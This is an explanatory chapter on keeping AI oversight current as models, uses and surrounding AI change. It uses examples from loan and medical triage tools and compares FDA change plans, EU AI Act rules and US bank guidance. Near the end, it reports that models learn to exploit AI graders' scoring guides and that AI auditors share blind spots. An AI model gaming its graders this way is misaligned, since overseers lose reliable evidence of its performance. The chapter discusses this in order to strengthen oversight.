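Three kinds of change can make oversight out of date. The provider may update the model, for instance by retraining it on newer loans. The deployer may widen its use, perhaps by using a tool built for $10,000 loans on $100,000 ones. Or other AI systems may become more capable while the tool stays the same. Applicants can then use chatbots to write convincing business plans or forge payslips, and checks that used to catch bad applications stop working.

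An update that improves the model can still make oversight worse, because the same officers may then add more errors than they remove. After a major update, the programme should repeat the planted-error test as well as the accuracy tests. It should also check which version each branch is running, since many organisations kept using Epic's old sepsis model long after the revised one came out.

Outsiders are least likely to notice a change when a system is put to wider use, because the software itself can stay the same. Without the vendor ever knowing, a hospital that bought a tool for triaging adults may start using it for children, or use its admission estimates to decide how many nurses to call in.

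### When to retest and when to reclassify

A yearly review would miss most of these changes for months. It is safer to list the events that require action and name someone to watch for each.

| Event | What the programme should do |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model, or its answers change without explanation | Rerun the standard test cases and the planted-error test |
| The credit bureau changes its data format | Run the tool silently on the new data first |
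| The tool takes on larger loans or a new kind of applicant | Start a new pilot for those cases |
| Forging a document becomes cheap and easy | Add such forgeries to the tests |
| Some decisions take effect before an officer sees them | Classify the system again |
| The tool sends its output to other software, or more lenders adopt it | Classify the system again |
| The staff who could do the work by hand leave | Classify the system again |

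Retesting shows whether the tool still works, while reclassifying it means rating severity, reversibility and coupling again. Reclassification is needed because the tool may now do more damage when it fails, even if it fails no more often than before.

More autonomy moves a system towards the red zone because people have less time to step in, and tighter coupling does so because a failure can spread. Suppose the water company lets its pump software control chlorine dosing too, connects it to every station, and removes the separate controller that blocks large changes. One fault could then make people ill in several towns before anyone noticed. The loan tool could gain as much autonomy and stay orange, because a wrongful refusal rarely does severe and permanent harm. The people who classify the system have to write down where the border between orange and red lies.

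Small changes can add up to a large one that nobody reviewed. Suppose the programme reclassifies the tool only when a single change raises the share of automatic decisions by at least ten percentage points. Ten increases of eight points each would take that share from 10% to 90% without a review. The programme should compare each proposed version with the system as it stood at the last full classification.

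A programme can also make a good case for a better reversibility rating if rehearsals show that staff can find and correct every wrong refusal within a week. It makes sense to tighten controls as soon as a risk appears and to loosen them only on evidence, but never loosening them would lead to what Titus calls zone inflation. Each added restriction should have a date on which someone must justify keeping it.

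### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators need to review some updates to stay informed about the products on sale, but reviewing every update would delay repairs as well as improvements. Since December 2022, American law has allowed a compromise for medical devices called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again.

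A plan has three parts, as set out in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every site will get the same version.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.
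- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests deal with the risks.

The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the three parts remain and most changes to the plan itself still need a new application.

A planned change may improve accuracy, add compatible equipment, or tune the device for a group of patients within the population it was already meant for. It can't change the device's intended use. The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices:

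| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for intensive care patients who become unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability in advance |
| Software that analyses skin photographs for doctors | Use on smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to catch more of them | Flagging collapsed lungs as well |

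In the feeding-tube example, the new function detects collapsed lungs as accurately as the old one detects misplaced tubes. The manufacturer still has to apply for authorisation because the plan didn't include detecting collapsed lungs. A planned change can need an application too. For example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so the existing authorisation no longer covers the change.

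The guidance isn't binding, but the law it's based on is, so a manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an illegal device. The FDA can have the device seized or ask a court to stop the sales.

The alarm example also shows how to keep small losses from adding up. The retrained alarm may catch slightly fewer unstable patients than the original device, but only within a fixed margin. Suppose the original catches 90% and the margin is two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each update with the previous one, the figure could fall to 80% after five updates. Comparing every update with the original keeps it at 88% or above.

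Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original, on patients whose data was not used in the retraining. For subgroups of patients, it was compared with the prior version. That is sound for a first update, but over several updates, performance for a subgroup could fall slightly each time, so the manufacturer should also compare subgroup results with those of the original.

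FDA also suggests questions for manufacturers to answer in the protocol, including whether they have criteria for rolling back an update. Another is whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell patients and users about any differences that matter for treatment. A manufacturer that did this would look for its past mistakes with each update, which is the first step in repairing them.

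Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found similarly low use from 2023 to 2025 and called it a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A device without a plan may still get updates through new applications, or its maker may not intend to change it. The FDA also asks that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, which is hard for a company that doesn't yet know what it will learn from real patients.

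The plans have weaknesses even when manufacturers use them. The FDA doesn't intend to check again whether a change made under a plan was good enough, so the manufacturer tests and approves its own updates. If an update goes wrong, the agency may have to learn of it from adverse-event reports, which Babic, Cohen and colleagues consider poorly suited to AI. A plan also binds only the manufacturer, so it doesn't prevent a hospital from starting to use an adult triage tool on children.

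### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider decided on and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

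The European exemption resembles the American change plan. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) compares the two and finds that continuous monitoring of a model's predictions is expected under both. The article adds that, before approval, manufacturers should describe the measures and patient groups for this monitoring.

The rules differ in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan at least once. Providers of most systems on the EU's list, including credit tools, assess their own compliance. The same company therefore decides which changes to plan, whether an unplanned change is substantial, and whether the changed system passes. A regulator can question these decisions later if it finds out about them.

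European law covers deployers more fully. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it gives another system a new purpose that is high-risk. A hospital that turned bed-planning software into a triage tool would therefore take on the vendor's duties. But a lender that starts using a credit tool for loans ten times as large could argue that the purpose hasn't changed, because it is still scoring credit.

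### Guidance for American banks

American bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that a bank validate a model before first use and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. If performance differs meaningfully from expectations, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

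Much of this would suit the loan programme. A bank that wants to use a model for a new purpose should consider analysing that use further and check whether its existing controls are enough. If it treats a model as unimportant, it should watch for conditions that would make the model important, which amounts to watching for a change of zone. The bank should also consider how several models could fail together because they share data or assumptions. Vendors' models need the same validation and monitoring, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

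But the guidance has three large gaps. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can, however, act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The 2011 version recommended reviewing each model at least once a year, while the new one lets the bank decide how often. The new version's definition of model risk also covers only financial consequences. A bank that wrongly refuses the baker loses a little interest, so the harm to her could barely affect its risk rating.

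The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that replaces its scoring formula with an agent is therefore no longer covered by the guidance for that model, just as the decisions become harder to reconstruct, and is expected to rely on its own risk management instead. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the three agencies, announces a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. It also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

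| Change | US medical device with a plan | EU high-risk system | Large US bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining on newer data | Follow the plan | No new assessment if the system keeps learning and the provider documented the change in advance | The bank decides how much to revalidate |
| New purpose | New application | New assessment | Consider further analysis |
| Replacing the model with an AI agent | New application, unless the plan covers it | New assessment if it affects compliance | Outside the guidance |
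| Penalty for ignoring the rule | Seizure or a court order | Fines | None for ignoring the guidance itself |

The FDA's version is the strictest, and the bank guidance is the easiest to adapt to an unexpected change. A deployer of an orange-zone system could reasonably borrow the FDA's fixed pass marks and the banks' attention to new uses and shared failures.

### Sixteen more months

The EU's rule on substantial modification will have little effect on credit and triage tools for some time, because the high-risk duties it protects haven't started. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin. The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new dates:

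| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The official reason for the delay is that companies had no finished standards to follow. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* also cites member states' lateness in setting up their authorities and assessment systems, and a heavier burden on companies than expected. The lack of standards is a fair reason for some delay, because a provider that built its logs and tests in early 2026 might have had to rebuild them when the standards appeared.

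Critics disagree about what the EU should have done instead. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. EDRi objects that the changes weaken protection. Both complaints can be right, since a delay only postpones the burdens and leaves the public without the Act's protections in the meantime. A private lender's tool that handles 400 applications a day would make almost 140,000 decisions in the extra 16 months. The GDPR and lending laws still apply to those decisions, but the Act's duties on logs, human oversight and monitoring do not.

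The amendment also clarifies an exemption for older systems. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements. According to the recitals published by the European Union, a significant change to the design ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply in full.

This gives providers a reason to avoid redesigning old tools. Suppose a company sells its first copy of a credit model in November 2027. Two years later, interest rates have changed and the model is wrongly refusing more people. If fixing it takes a significant redesign, the company has to pay for both the fix and full compliance, but it can keep selling the faulty version without paying for either. An exemption with an end date would also have spared regulators and assessors from having to deal with a large number of old systems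 on a single day. The Act already sets such a date for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline would cover the government loan programme's tool, but a private bank's old tool would have no deadline.

Another postponement is possible. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans, which leaves providers three months before the duties begin. Most of the harmonised standards are still missing too.

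### What faster AI means for a fixed tool

AI capability has been growing much faster than legislation. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published a widely used measure in March 2025. It timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then worked out how long a task each AI model could complete about half the time. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and the newest models suggested a faster pace. At the slower rate, over the 16 months of the European delay it would grow by a factor of

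2^(16/7) ≈ 4.9.

The loan formula doesn't improve in this way. Unless someone changes it, it will give the same application the same score in 2027 as in 2026, so a regulator can't infer from METR's trend that an installed credit or triage tool has become more dangerous. The trend is also little help in predicting how quickly new credit models will improve. METR's tasks have answers that people can check at once, while whether a borrower repays may depend on things that couldn't be in the application, such as an illness or a new competitor.

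Even when a tool stays the same, the people around it change. Suppose the programme's document checks caught 90% of forged payslips in 2026, and a test with forgeries from the latest image software shows that they now catch 40%. The scoring model works as before, but with less reliable information. The programme should repeat this test whenever much better forgery tools appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

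Better AI can also produce more work than people can check. Suppose the programme replaces its score with an agent that writes a long report on each applicant, and a proper review takes 20 minutes instead of two. The ten reviewers can then check 210 cases a day instead of 2,100. The reports may be more accurate than the old scores, but reviewers can't verify that by reading only the summaries.

A tool can also become the riskier choice without changing. If a newer triage model misses fewer critical illnesses in a trial on the hospital's own patients, keeping the old one harms people even though its error rate hasn't risen. General progress in AI is a good reason to run that trial, but it doesn't guarantee that the newer model will do better.

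### The pacing problem

The worry that technology outruns its regulators long predates today's AI. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in which a technology is easy to change early on, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. When only one branch used the loan tool, the programme could have dropped it in an afternoon, but had too few cases to know whether it should. Once every branch uses the tool and the programme has let half its officers go, it has the evidence but can't easily act on it.

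*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a review of 130 studies, treats Collingridge's dilemma as part of the pacing problem, in which AI grows exponentially while oversight improves linearly. The linear trend for oversight is an illustration, not a measurement. Collingridge's dilemma would remain even if AI stopped improving, because a loan would still take a year or more to go bad. The pacing problem, however, depends on how fast oversight moves relative to AI, and institutions differ greatly in speed. The FDA reissued its guidance on change plans after eight months, while bank regulators took 15 years to replace their guidance.

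One remedy is adaptive rules, where lawmakers keep the duty in the law but let a regulator update the details, or make a rule start when some condition is met. The Commission's original proposal for the postponement used a condition. It would have started the high-risk duties a set time after the standards were ready, and no later than the dates that are now law. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. A company would struggle to hire staff for a duty that might begin in six months or in 18. Adaptive rules are also easy to loosen, and companies have more time to lobby over technical details than the applicants do. Lawmakers could limit this risk by letting regulators change test methods and thresholds but not rights, such as the right to an explanation or an appeal.

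Continuous assurance replaces the occasional audit with tests that run all the time. It suits a model that changes often, and would probably have caught the Toronto hospital's file-format problem within days. But it can't speed up the outcomes, so a lender still waits a year to learn who defaulted. Tests also become less reliable when they are reused. A provider that tries 20 bad versions against the same test data will probably see one pass by luck, and the same can happen to a team that retries its stage gate every month. The provider therefore needs a regular supply of new test data that its developers haven't seen. In medicine or lending, that means more real cases with checked outcomes, which cost far more than computing time.

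AI could do some of the auditing. A language model can read all 10,000 of a day's files, which the ten reviewers never could, and flag those that look wrong. But it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose two AI auditors each miss 10% of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those errors will get past both. But if both always miss the same 5%, at least 5% will get through however many similar auditors the programme adds.

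*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses this problem for language models that grade medical AI. It cites evidence that graders from different model families share errors, and that models trained on medical scoring guides learn to exploit them. The article acknowledges that much of this evidence is in preprints. It also warns that a grader can drift, so a rise in a tool's average grade after the grader is updated may not mean the tool has improved. A deployer can check for drift by testing each new version of the grader on the same set of cases that human experts have graded.

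Regulators haven't settled how far to trust such graders. The FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating them, and a 2026 discussion paper asks how the agency should evaluate an AI that supervises other AI. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that when a manufacturer's AI grader picks an update, the manufacturer should also document an independent clinical evaluation of that update. This gives up some of the speed of AI grading, but the graders would still be useful for deciding which updates are worth a clinician's time.

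The remaining remedy is to release AI more slowly. Amin and colleagues want gates that automatically halt a release when a system breaks a safety condition, so that companies under commercial pressure can't trade safety for other goals. These gates work only for harms that people already know how to test for, so they don't address Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns harms that no one can test for yet. Slower release also prolongs any harm the new system would have prevented, and a company that waits may lose customers to faster competitors.

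A deployer can delay adopting new versions without anyone's permission. The loan programme could wait three months before installing each one, while other lenders find the faults. This works only if some lenders go first and report what they find. The programme would also need an exception for security fixes, because attackers can use a published weakness against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.
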